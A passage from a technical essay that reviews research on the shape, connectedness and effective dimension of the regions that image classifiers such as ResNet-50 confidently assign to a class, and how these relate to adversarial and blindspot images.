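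3. Undo the weights. The inputs that give y = Wᵀx + b are W(WᵀW)⁻¹(y − b) + ker Wᵀ, where ker Wᵀ is the flat space of changes to x that have no effect on y. Every y has such inputs, because the layer is no wider than the one before and W has full rank. Sliding a flat space along a connected set sweeps out another connected set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer, down to the pixels.

Nguyen and colleagues state the theorem for decision regions, but the argument also covers superlevel sets. The goose confidence is above p exactly when

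Σ exp(z_k − z_goose) < 1/p − 1,

where the sum runs over all the other classes k. Each term is the exponential of a linear function of the last hidden activations, so the sum is a convex function, and the points where a convex function stays below a fixed value form a convex set. Steps 2 to 4 then go through unchanged. Suppose that such a network gives an altered terrier photograph a goose confidence above 0.99. The altered picture must have a path to every goose photograph above 0.99, and the confidence stays above 0.99 all the way.

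The proof does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so a network with random weights would also have connected regions. Connectedness in these networks is therefore not evidence that they learned anything about geese.

Being able to produce only connected regions can even be a handicap. Nguyen and colleagues rotated one handwritten 1 to make two classes, "red" for rotations between −5 and 5 degrees and "blue" for rotations of 15 to 20 degrees in either direction. The natural blue region is in two pieces with red in between, but a network with one hidden layer of 784 leaky ReLU units, as many as the image has pixels, can only produce a connected one. They trained such a network to zero training error and found a path from a left-leaning 1, through an adversarially altered upright 1, to a right-leaning 1. The network confidently classified every image on the path as blue, although many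 looked like members of the red class. In a network with 200 hidden units trained on all ten digits, a similar path joined two different-looking 5s through an altered 4.

These in-between images are similar to the dog-like goose, and here the architecture alone guarantees that some connection exists. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a network should have a layer wider than its input, so that the region for one class can consist of separate pieces. ResNet-50 has a layer much wider than its input but still has blindspot images, so narrow layers can't be the general explanation for them.

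### Why the proof doesn't reach ResNet-50

The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters at 112 by 112 positions, producing 802,816 outputs from 150,528 inputs. This is more than five times the width the theorem allows. The network also uses ReLUs, and it has shortcuts that add a layer's input to a later layer's output, whereas the theorem is about a plain chain of layers.

Widening can split a region, as it does in a network from Nguyen and colleagues that takes only two pixel values as input. The first layer has one unit, which adds the two values to get t. The next layer has two units, one that rises as t rises and one that rises as t falls, and both are leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs. Their sum is a V-shaped function of t. The network picks the first class wherever this sum is above 1, which happens when t is greater than 2 or less than −4. The region for that class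 is therefore two half-planes with a strip of the other class between them. Step 3 of the proof fails here because the two units can only produce outputs on a bent line in the plane, and a bent line can enter a convex region, leave it and enter it again.

The guarantee can fail with one extra unit. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on two-dimensional data, and the regions were connected with two hidden units but disconnected with three. They also constructed a small ReLU network that meets every condition of the guarantee except the one on the activation function, and it has a region in two pieces.

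A weaker result holds for narrow networks, meaning those with no layer wider than the input. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that every connected piece of such a network's decision regions is unbounded if the activation function is ReLU or any continuous, strictly monotonic function. A region may still be in several pieces, but none of them can be completely surrounded by other classes. This is because enclosing a point in d dimensions takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries (three lines in a plane, for example), and a layer of d units provides only d. Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020) also proved, in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, that over any bounded set of inputs, a narrow network with a single output reaches its highest value on the edge of the set.

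Beise and colleagues tested the island theorem by training ReLU networks to tell a sphere from a larger sphere around it, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. They trained 24 combinations of dimension, depth and width 100 times each. No network as narrow as its input reached 100 per cent test accuracy, because that would have required an island. But on the digit collection MNIST and two similar datasets, networks much narrower than the input could label every training image correctly. Real classes evidently don't sit inside one another as the spheres do, so the restriction has little effect on them.

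Both theorems also allow pixel values to be any real numbers. A screen shows only values between 0 and 1, so the displayable images fill a box, and two pieces that are separate inside the box may join outside it. Beise and colleagues give an example of this in a square and note that it also works for leaky ReLU. So even a network that met the conditions of Nguyen and colleagues' theorem could have a goose region in several pieces among displayable images.

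These results imply only that a wide network could have disconnected regions. Finding out whether trained networks have them requires experiments.

### Paths between images with the same label

The first such experiment, in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), used CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. Their algorithm looks for a path between two images with the same predicted label that stays inside the decision region. It tries a straight line first. If the line leaves the region, the algorithm checks the midpoint and, if the label there is wrong, makes the smallest change that restores the right one. It then repeats these steps on each half of the path until the whole path stays inside the region.

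They ran it on 1,000 pairs in each of three situations. In every pair, one end was an ordinary validation image. The other end was:

- another validation image with the same predicted label;
- an image with a different predicted label, adversarially altered to get the same one;
- random noise, altered in the same way.

The algorithm found a path for all 3,000 pairs, and the paths were close to straight. Even the noise images were connected to photographs. These are perhaps the most informative cases, because noise altered to count as "puma" is a good candidate for a separate piece of the region, far from any real puma.

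The published algorithm has no rule for stopping if it can't find a path. If two images lay in separate pieces with a wide gap between them, it would keep halving forever, so the lack of failures is evidence against such gaps. It could still miss a very thin gap, because it checks each stretch of a path only at sample points.

Fawzi and colleagues also found that the regions aren't convex. A random mixture of two images from the same region had the right label about 80 per cent of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't. One of their measurements on CIFAR-10 helps to explain why the line between two images usually stays in the region. They identified 200 directions in image space along which the decision boundary curves sharply near many different images, and to which the network is especially sensitive. A random direction has about √(200/3,072), or a quarter, of its length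 within the space these directions span. The share was 64 per cent for an adversarial perturbation computed for a small network called LeNet, but only 10 per cent for the difference between two images. Moving from one photograph to another therefore mostly changes the image in directions to which the network isn't very sensitive.

### How many sample points make a path?

Every experiment in this section checks a finite number of images, so any conclusion about the rest is an inference. A proof also requires a limit K on how much the confidence can change per unit of distance. If neighbouring samples on a line are a distance h apart and the lowest sampled confidence is q, then every point on the line is within h/2 of a sample, so the confidence is at least q − Kh/2 everywhere on it.

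The figures for the goose and the terrier give a rough estimate of how many samples this would take. A typical source and target are about 149 apart in ℓ2 distance (an RMSE of 0.385 times 388), while the goose confidence falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 within about 3.1, so K is at least 0.32. Even if K were that small, one would need about 240 evenly spaced samples to be sure that the confidence never drops more than 0.1 below the lowest sampled value. The upper bounds on K that one can prove for a deep network, by multiplying together bounds for its layers, are usually far larger, and the number of samples grows in proportion.

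Balasubramanian and colleagues also measured confidence over triangles with a source image at one corner and LST outputs at the other two. They used 66 evenly spaced images per triangle, with 11 on each edge. Neighbouring images on an edge are about 15 apart, so confidence could collapse completely and recover between them. There is no particular reason to think this happens often, and sharp dips would show up in some of the many thousands of samples. But the finding that confidence stays high along the lines is statistical and doesn't prove that it does so along any particular line.

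Nguyen and colleagues divided each of their digit lines into 10,000 parts. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) proposes choosing the spacing from a limit like K, so that the output is nearly linear between neighbouring samples. Their network had smooth activation functions and was small enough for this to be practical.

### Are the ships in a star?

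That network had 12 layers and told CIFAR-10 ships from planes with 84 per cent test accuracy. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, numbers that summarise an image's coarse structure and main details, instead of the pixels. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary examined the straight line between every pair of test ships that the network classified correctly, and 89 per cent of these lines stayed entirely in the "ship" region. The least-connected ship had such lines to 220 others, and every pair was joined by some chain of them. They conclude that the region is "star-shaped".

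Their figures don't establish that the region is star-like in the strict sense, which requires a centre with an unbroken straight line to every other point. Checking for a centre requires the number of lines from the best-connected ship, but they give the number for the worst-connected one. The test set has 1,000 ships, so if the network was equally accurate on ships and planes, about 840 were in the comparison and the worst-connected ship had lines to roughly a quarter of them. Even a ship with lines to all the others would be a centre only for the ships in the sample, since the region also contains countless images that aren't in any test set.

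A disc with a small hole in the middle would produce the same pattern. Most straight lines between its points miss the hole, and a chain of such lines joins every pair, but the disc has no centre, because from any point the hole blocks the straight line to some points on the far side. The ship experiment does support the conclusions that the sampled ships lie in one connected piece and that this piece isn't convex, although a single straight line that left the region between two ships would have been enough to show the second.

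In a star-like set, every loop can shrink to a point without leaving the set, because each point on the loop can slide along a straight line to the centre. A loop around the hole in the disc can't shrink this way. So one loop that provably can't shrink to a point within a region would show that the region isn't star-like, whatever centre one chooses.

### Filling in loops

Swaminathan and Akgün looked for such loops in six ImageNet networks, including ResNet-50 and two kinds of vision transformer. For each of the 1,000 labels they took the first four images that a network gave that label, and joined them in a ring with paths made by the method of Fawzi and colleagues. A loop can shrink to a point exactly when it is the rim of a surface, possibly a crumpled one, that stays inside the region. They therefore tried to build the surface:

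1. Stretch a four-cornered patch across the loop by blending the four images.
2. Test a grid of points on the patch. If all of them have the right label, accept it.
3. Otherwise cut it into four smaller patches. Wherever a new corner in the interior has the wrong label, nudge that image just far enough to restore the right one.
4. Repeat for each smaller patch. Once a patch measures at most half a grey level across, accept it if its four corners have the right label, without testing its interior.
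5. If patches remain after 14 rounds of cutting, record the loop as unresolved.

They filled all 6,000 loops. The surfaces had an average of about 24,000 patches for DenseNet-121 and 4,500 for Swin-T, one of the transformers. 61 of the surfaces came from a later run, because some starting images had failed a check or an output was missing.

Swaminathan and Akgün also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They filled all 2,000 loops for two trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 for two networks with random weights. Without adjustment, a random network gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score. This spread the labels out but also changed the regions, so the difference isn't purely an effect of training.

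The other 643 loops reached the limit of 14 rounds without being filled. They may still have fillings, but the result shows that the procedure can fail, which makes its perfect score on trained networks more interesting. Each of these loops already had its four connecting paths, so the experiment also suggests that images with the same label are usually connected in a random network, even where loops are hard to fill.

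Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether the procedure could also fill a loop that has no filling, in which case a perfect score would mean little. They used an artificial region in 3,072 dimensions that forms a ring in two coordinates and leaves the other 3,070 free, so the high dimension doesn't close the hole. With a hole 12 grey levels in radius, the procedure left 14,732 patches unresolved for a loop around the hole but needed only one patch for a loop beside it. When they shrank the hole, the procedure still detected it at a radius of half a grey level but missed it at a quarter of a grey level and below.

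This cut-off is expected from step 4. Moving the corners out of a hole leaves some patch with corners on opposite sides of it, about one diameter apart. If the diameter is half a grey level or less, the patch passes without its interior being tested.

The same step limits what the results for real networks can show. Swaminathan and Akgün repeated the construction with other size limits, and compared 112 loops that they could fill at all four:

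| Size at which a patch needs only correct corners (grey levels) | Average number of patches | Deepest round of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2,636 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 8,899 | 10 |
| 0.125 | 29,514 | 11 |

Each time the limit on patch size halves, the procedure cuts exactly one round deeper. So in the difficult places it evidently stops because the patches have become small enough, not because it has reached an easier part of the region. Each halving also multiplies the number of patches by about 3.3. That number would roughly double if the difficult places lay along a few curves in the surface, and quadruple if they filled a fixed share of its area, so they seem to cover a good deal of the surface.

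According to Salvatore and colleagues, the confident region of each class comes very close to every image. If the region consisted of countless separate specks less than half a grey level apart, the procedure could jump from speck to speck and wrongly report a filled loop. A check by Swaminathan and Akgün counts against this. They tested two Swin-T surfaces at 8,450 evenly spaced points, and 8,444 had the right label. The six failures were all inside patches too small for a grid test. Separate specks would have produced many more failures. One of the surfaces had over 14,000 patches, so it wasn't an easy case. Similar checks on the other networks would strengthen the evidence.

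At the other size limits, the nudging failed to restore the label in 13 of 588 attempts, so the perfect score applies to only one setting. The loops were also all of one type, with four photographs joined by nearly straight paths. A hole in the region would affect only a loop that winds around it, and the region could have holes that no loop of this type goes around. Swaminathan and Akgün didn't search for loops that would be hard to fill.

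### Connected at what confidence?

The experiments on paths and loops concern decision regions. They give little evidence about the part of a region where the classifier is confident, because they repair images with the wrong label by moving them to points at or near the region's edge. Fawzi and colleagues apply the smallest change that restores the label, and Swaminathan and Akgün finish each repair by searching back towards the edge. At such points "goose" barely beats the runner-up, so its confidence can't be much above 0.5. Much of a path or surface with many repairs may therefore have far lower confidence than a real goose photograph.

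The best evidence on confident regions comes from Vrabel and colleagues, who connected pairs of images with bent paths. In every case they tried, they found a path with confidence above 0.999, though they show examples instead of a success rate over thousands of pairs. In one case, they used an optimiser to create two images that GoogLeNet classified as golf balls with almost no loss, and they connected the two with a path that had a single bend. One image looked a little like a golf ball, and the other was a fine-grained pattern with no recognisable object.

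An untrained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, gave much the same result with inputs of 32 by 32 pixels. Four straight segments connected two images optimised for the same "class" (an arbitrary output in an untrained network), and the loss stayed below 0.001 along the whole path. During training on CIFAR-10, the loss barriers on straight lines between such images shrank at first and then levelled off. Training therefore seems to straighten the paths more than it creates them.

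Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that connectedness results mainly from high dimension. They draw on percolation theory, which studies when randomly filled cells in a grid join into a path across it. They divide image space into cubes so small that the network's output hardly varies within any of them, and suppose that each cube falls into a narrow range of outputs with probability p, independently of the others. A cube in d dimensions has so many neighbours that almost all cubes in that range join one giant cluster. The chance that a cube in the range is left out is roughly e^(−pd), which is about 5 in 100 trillion for d = 3,072 and p = 0.01.

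The independence assumption is false, as they acknowledge, so they offer a conjecture with a proof sketch rather than a theorem. They expect connections to be more likely than under independence, because the network is continuous and the cubes are tiny, so neighbouring cubes have nearly the same output. But this correlation needn't make connections more likely for every function. For example, the sum of two smooth bumps, exp(−‖x − a‖²) + exp(−‖x − b‖²) with a and b far apart, has similar values at nearby points, yet the set where it exceeds 0.5 is in two pieces in any number of dimensions. If random networks do have connected superlevel sets, the reason must lie partly in the kind of functions they compute, which the sketch doesn't address.

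If image A has a confident path to B and B has one to C, then A has one to C, so a modest number of paths can connect many images. LST joins a goose photograph to its blindspot images, and the bent paths join photographs of one class to each other and to some ordinary adversarial examples. If both findings hold for the same network at the same confidence, all of these images lie in one connected piece of its superlevel set. Sampling cannot rule out a small isolated pocket elsewhere, and a failed search for a path wouldn't prove that a pocket is isolated, because a longer, more crooked path might exist.

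### What the star-like claim adds

Balasubramanian and colleagues say that LST reveals a "star-like substructure" in superlevel sets. In their description, the goose photograph sits in the middle, and straight lines lead from it to pictures of a terrier, a meerkat, a cleaver and so on, with the classifier staying confident along each line. This is true if the classifier does stay confident, but the shape itself isn't a discovery. Any set of line segments that share an endpoint, even a single segment, is star-like, because you can reach any point in it from the shared endpoint by moving along a segment.

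The endpoints of the segments matter, because the goose set of a flawless classifier would also contain bundles like this. Its segments would lead from one picture of a goose to others, and none would end at a picture of a terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that there may be as many segments as there are images in all the other classes. They chose their targets at random, so extrapolating to ordinary photographs seems reasonable.

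Their term "substructure" refers to only part of the superlevel set. A typical source photograph is not a centre of the whole set. The set also contains ordinary adversarial examples with a high goose confidence, and the straight lines from the photograph to them usually leave the set. Many lines to other photographs of the same class also leave it. If the confidence is 0.99 at both ends of a line, the typical dip that Vrabel and colleagues measured would lower it to about 0.62, well below the 0.9 threshold of the superlevel set.

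Nobody has ruled out that some other image is a centre of the whole set. But LST works from almost any source photograph, so it is more natural to picture the set as many overlapping bundles of segments, one around each photograph, with no overall centre. The segments have no volume, so even a vast number of them could take up a negligible part of image space.

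## How much of image space does one class take up?

The region that an ordinary classifier confidently assigns to one class comes close to almost every image, but nobody has measured what share of image space it fills. LST finds only line segments, so Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence on the triangles between them, and Salvatore and colleagues estimated how many of the thousands of dimensions of image space the whole region extends in.

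### The area between two limbs

The goose photograph and two of its blindspot images, one that looks like a terrier and one that looks like a meerkat, form the corners of a triangle in image space. Every point of the triangle is a blend of the three pictures. The classifier's confidence in "goose" usually stays high along the two sides that meet at the goose photograph. It would collapse just off those sides if the goose region consisted only of thin paths, but would stay high between them if the region also filled the space between the paths.

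For each of about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ten triangles, one for every pair of the photograph's five blindspot images. They report the mean confidence in the source class, and the fraction of points where that confidence is no more than a margin δ below its value at the source photograph. They did the same on CIFAR-10 with nine targets per source.

| Normally trained network | Source photograph | Mean over triangle | Fraction within δ = 0.1 | Fraction within δ = 0.3 | Mean away from the two sides |
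|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| DeiT-S (ImageNet) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| WideResNet-28 (CIFAR-10) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, leaves out 21 of the 66 points sampled in each triangle. Those 21 lie on the two sides that meet at the source image, where confidence was already known to be high, so removing them gives a fairer idea of the confidence between those sides.

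At about half the points in the triangle, the ResNet-50's confidence is within 0.1 of its confidence on the photograph. Widening that margin to 0.3 adds only three per cent of the points, and the remaining 46 per cent must have an average confidence of about 0.1. So confidence falls sharply at the edge of the web, and few points have intermediate values.

The network's confidence is highest near the source image. Balasubramanian and colleagues also ran LST with fewer or smaller steps, which leaves the corners of the triangle short of their targets. The mean confidence was 0.998 with the corners about a third of the way to their targets, 0.91 at 63 per cent, 0.70 at 87 per cent and 0.56 at 98 per cent. Every picture in the smallest triangle is at least two-thirds goose, and people would presumably say "goose" as well, so the high confidence there is not a fault in the network. Even in the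 full triangle, the goose is the largest ingredient across a third of the area. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence is harder to justify, because it stays high across four-fifths of the triangle.

These results rule out isolated threads, but they don't show that the region is solid. A triangle, like a line, has zero volume in 150,528 dimensions. These triangles are also a special case, because the network confidently assigns all three corners to the source class. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest extending the test to shapes with more corners, but name the curse of dimensionality as the obstacle. With 11 points on each edge, a shape with 11 corners needs 184,756 points, and one with 21 corners needs about 30 million.

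### Sampling the region from static

Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole region instead of a slice. They drew each sample by projected gradient ascent:

1. Set every pixel value to a random number between 0 and 1, which gives an image of static.
2. Move the image a small way in the direction that raises the logarithm of the class's confidence fastest.
3. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end of it.
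4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the confidence passes 0.9 (0.8 in the ImageNet experiments).

They repeated this up to a million times per class, and then estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of points in two ways.

One estimate is the participation ratio. Let λ₁ to λ_D be the variances of the cloud along its D principal axes. Then

d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If all the variances are equal, this gives D. A cigar-shaped cloud in three dimensions with variances 4, 1 and 1 gives 6²/18 = 2. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count of the nonzero variances, because small ones hardly affect it. For example, a cloud with a variance of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in another 3,062 has a participation ratio of 17, although it extends in all 3,072.

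The other estimate comes from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d’Errico and colleagues, 2017). It uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius, so if the samples are evenly dense out to the second neighbour, the chance that r₂/r₁ exceeds a number μ is μ⁻ᵈ. On a plane, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in one case out of four. In 20 dimensions, this happens about once in a million cases. Ratios very close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension, and fitting the formula to the observed ratios gives d.

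Facco and colleagues tested the method only up to dimension 20. In much higher dimensions it needs an impossible number of samples, and Salvatore and colleagues found that their estimates were still rising at a million samples. They treat these estimates as lower bounds, which is reasonable but not guaranteed to be right, since Facco and colleagues saw the method overestimate the dimension of cubes with sharp edges.

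### Three thousand dimensions against ten

| Set of images | Dimensions available | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Confident region of an ordinary WideResNet-28 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not given |
| Confident region of an ordinary ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not given |

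The samples from the ordinary networks look like static to people. Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so there must be exponentially many images that the network confidently assigns to a class but people would not. They call this "exponential misalignment".

Salvatore and colleagues found the same with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between them. The researchers collected images that scored at least 0.6 for a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom". At 224 by 224 pixels, the participation ratio was over 135,000 and the nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 3,450, compared with about 20 and 45 for real photographs of such scenes. With 32 by 32 inputs, they got 2,650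 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck".

The region for a control phrase, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", had the same dimension as those of the meaningful phrases, to within statistical error, and its samples looked like the same static. So the size of these regions evidently has little to do with the concept. The threshold of 0.6 complicates the comparison with photographs, because photographs typically score only about 0.3 for a simple phrase that describes them, while static scores about 0.25. The region above 0.6 therefore leaves out ordinary pictures of cats.

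### Why dimension might matter for robustness

Salvatore and colleagues propose that high dimension explains adversarial examples, because a region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image. To illustrate this, they model the region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional image space.

Pick a random image x and let c be the centre of the ellipsoid, also random. Each pixel value of x and of c has a variance of 1/12, so each coordinate of the difference x − c has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions, and moving around inside it can't reduce the distance along those. They contribute an expected squared distance of

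(D − d)/6

With D = 3,072, the directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend contribute 509 to the squared distance for a 20-dimensional ellipsoid and 2 for a 3,060-dimensional one. The other directions add to this if the ellipsoid doesn't extend far enough along them. In simulations by Salvatore and colleagues, the total squared distance was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. On the same scale, the squared distance between two random images is 512.

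The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an RMSE of about 33 grey levels, which anyone would notice, whereas the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows a squared distance of at most 3. Real regions come much closer than the model's ellipsoids, so their shape must matter as well as their dimension. Salvatore and colleagues point out that dimension alone can't determine the distance.

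They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. The ratio differed greatly between classes. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, it was 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Samples from these two regions, unlike most, looked like the animals. At a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, the regions had not shrunk much, and in one such network the ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs.

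The distance that samples moved from static followed the same trend. It approached zero for the highest-dimensional regions, while the squared distance reached about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. These distances are upper bounds, because following the gradient may not lead to the nearest image in the region. For trucks, Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes, and the distances were slightly shorter than from static.

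### What the estimates inherit from the static

These figures can only be effective dimensions, which measure how widely the samples spread. In the strict sense of dimension, a superlevel set has the full 3,072 dimensions for every network. The set of images that people would call a goose also has 3,072, because nobody would change their answer over a difference of one grey level.

That makes the choice of samples crucial. If an image of static needs hardly any change before the network is confident that it shows a cat, a million such samples will spread in almost exactly the same way as a million images of untouched static. One can check how nearly this describes the published figures. According to Chun and colleagues, the participation ratio of a finite sample is biased downwards. When one observes every pixel, their approximation reduces to

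1/estimate ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(true value)

A similar calculation works for the nearest-neighbour method, because the distances between images of static cluster tightly around their average and their spread is easy to work out. For a million images of pure static, the two methods should give:

| Image size and estimator | Pure static (calculated) | Confident regions of ordinary networks (Salvatore and colleagues) |
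|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32, participation ratio | 3,063 | about 3,060 |
| 32 by 32, nearest neighbours | about 470 | at least 500 |
| 224 by 224, participation ratio | 130,800 | over 130,000 (ResNet-50), over 135,000 (CLIP) |
| 224 by 224, nearest neighbours | about 3,470 | at least 3,450 (CLIP) |

The agreement is close enough to suggest that, for ordinary networks, both estimators mostly measure the static. Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues support this. Samples from ordinary networks have variances that cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the 1/12 (about 0.083) of static, and they have the same flat frequency spectrum. CLIP with small inputs is a partial exception, because its estimate of 2,650 is clearly below the figure for static.

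Starting from photographs could give a very different dimension for the same region. Suppose we took a million photographs of things other than geese and changed each by about one grey level per pixel, until the network was confident that it showed a goose. The typical RMSE between two ImageNet photographs is 0.385, which implies a variance of about 0.074 per pixel value. A change of one grey level adds about a five-thousandth of that, so the altered photographs would have about the same participation ratio as the originals, which is probably in the tens. Salvatore and colleagues don't report a dimension for the samples that they started from photographs.

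This objection weakens the number more than the conclusion. The estimate comes out like that of static only because the samples barely had to move, and that is a fact about the network. A region with a member close to nearly every image of static must spread about as widely as static does. A low estimate from photographs would only show that those samples had explored a small part of it. An independent method also agrees: Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, found over 3,000 of 3,072 dimensions by searching random flat slices through training photographs, and report that the choice of starting images made no difference. (Fort and Ganguli worked on both studies.)

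But a region can spread widely without filling much of image space. For example, 3,072 thin sticks that cross at one point, each parallel to a different axis, have a participation ratio of 3,072 but almost no volume. The nearest-neighbour method should in principle identify the sticks as one-dimensional, because it uses only the immediate surroundings of each sample. This requires samples dense enough for neighbours to lie on the same stick, and a million samples in 3,072 dimensions are far too sparse.

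The fall in dimension and the rise in distance across the 18 networks are closely linked, although Salvatore and colleagues present them as two predictions that came true. Samples that barely move keep the high dimension of static, so the dimension can be low only where samples have moved a long way. Robust accuracy also involves distance, since it depends on whether a small change to a photograph can reach another class. But the samples start from static, so higher robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that they move further. A network could resist attacks on photographs and still confidently classify static after a tiny change. Moving far isn't enough to lower the dimension either, since samples that moved in unrelated directions would stay widely spread. In the robust networks, the samples must have moved towards a limited set of shared patterns, which people can recognise in a few classes.

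### What would people's region measure?

The figure of 10 to 20 describes photographs, which are only some of the images people would recognise. A fairer comparison would sample people's region in the same way, starting from static and changing it until someone confidently sees a goose. Nobody has done this, but a simple blend of static and goose photographs gives an idea of the result. The figures below assume 224 by 224 images, a participation ratio of 20 for the photographs and the variance of 0.074 used above.

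| Goose photograph in the blend | Participation ratio (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 20 |
| 50 per cent | 90 |
| 30 per cent | 1,000 |
| 20 per cent | 7,000 |
| 10 per cent | 80,000 |

People could almost certainly pick out the goose at 50 per cent, and probably at 30, because fine-grained static doesn't hide large shapes well. So the same procedure might give hundreds or thousands for people instead of 20, depending on how faint the goose can get before they lose confidence. That would narrow the gap to 130,000, perhaps by a lot.

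The distances allow a cleaner comparison between people and networks because they don't depend on how one defines a dimension. A person has to see some goose in the static, however faint, before calling it a goose, whereas an ordinary network becomes confident after changes that leave the picture looking like static.

### Counting the images

Salvatore and colleagues inferred "exponentially many" from dimension and didn't count the images. A region can have the full effective dimension and come extremely close to almost every image while taking up a negligible share of image space. For example, shrinking the cube of all 32 by 32 images towards its centre until each side is 0.9 long gives a smaller cube with a participation ratio of 3,072. Its squared distance from a typical random image is only about 0.26, yet it fills just 0.9³⁰⁷² of the original cube, or about 1 part in 10¹⁴⁰.

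A better argument for a large absolute number starts by supposing that the network's cat region comes within a squared distance of 10 of nearly every image of static. A ball of that radius fills about 1 part in 10¹⁹³⁰ of the cube, so the region needs at least roughly 10¹⁹³⁰ images to have one near every point. But a single CIFAR-10 photograph already has about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ versions that people can't tell apart, made by changing each value by at most one grey level. The region people see as cats therefore also contains exponentially many images, so the important comparison is how much larger the network's region is.

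Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and estimated how many of all possible images produce each output score. Random sampling fails at this because it almost never produces images with the rarer scores. Their method takes a random walk through image space, steering away from scores it has already visited often, and they estimate the counts from how much steering was needed. On black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels, where they could check all 33.5 million possibilities, the estimates matched the true counts almost exactly.

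Liu and colleagues used a network with a test accuracy of 97.8 per cent on 28 by 28 greyscale images. Most possible images scored around −55, while real digits scored between −20 and 12. They estimate that images with a score of −20 are rarer than those with the most common score by a factor of e²⁰⁰⁰, and images with a score of 18 by a factor of e⁵⁵⁰⁰. The second factor can't be right, since there are only 256⁷⁸⁴, or about e⁴³⁴⁷, images of this size. The estimate had evidently not converged at high scores.

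Liu and colleagues looked at hundreds of the images sampled on the walk, including many with the same scores as real digits, and found none that a person would recognise as a digit. This supports the view that unrecognisable images heavily outnumber recognisable ones among images with such scores, at least for this network. The same method had not fully converged on a ResNet-18 for the same two digits, and they say that images as large as ImageNet's will need more efficient samplers.

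## Why does training leave room for such regions?

Training corrects an ordinary classifier only on the images in its training set, so high goose confidence anywhere else in image space does not raise the training loss. This is probably the main reason the confident regions are so extensive. Experiments, mostly on small images, and proofs for two-layer networks support this explanation. Geometric explanations show that such regions are possible, but not that training should produce them.

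### Directions that change nothing

When a straight line crosses n linear pieces of a ReLU network, typically d − n directions leave a raw class score unchanged on every piece, as in this example with three pixel values and two pieces. Let the goose score be

z = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The last term is 0 where x₁ is smaller than x₂, so the gradient there is (1, 1, 1). The gradient is (2, 0, 1) where x₁ is larger. A change v does not affect the score on either piece if v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0 and 2v₁ + v₃ = 0. These two equations in three unknowns leave 3 − 2 = 1 direction, the multiples of (1, 1, −2). For example, (0.5, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) both score 1.6.

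For a real network, the count guarantees much less than it seems to. Even if the goose score stays constant, the goose confidence can change, because the terrier score may rise. Holding all 1,000 ImageNet scores fixed can use up 1,000 directions per piece, and the 150,528 directions would then run out after about 150 pieces. A line between two photographs probably crosses far more pieces than that. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone has 802,816 ReLUs, and the line enters a new piece whenever one of them switches on or off. If a fifth of them switched between the goose and the terrier, n would exceed d and the count would guarantee nothing, even for a single score.

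The pieces could still share many directions that barely change the score if their gradients are similar. There is some evidence that a network is sensitive mainly to changes in a few directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates, from a trained network's weights, a small set of directions in which small adversarial perturbations should lie. Removing those directions from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01 to 9.20 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42 per cent. But the calculation applies only within one linear piece, so it doesn't show that distant pieces share their insensitive directions.

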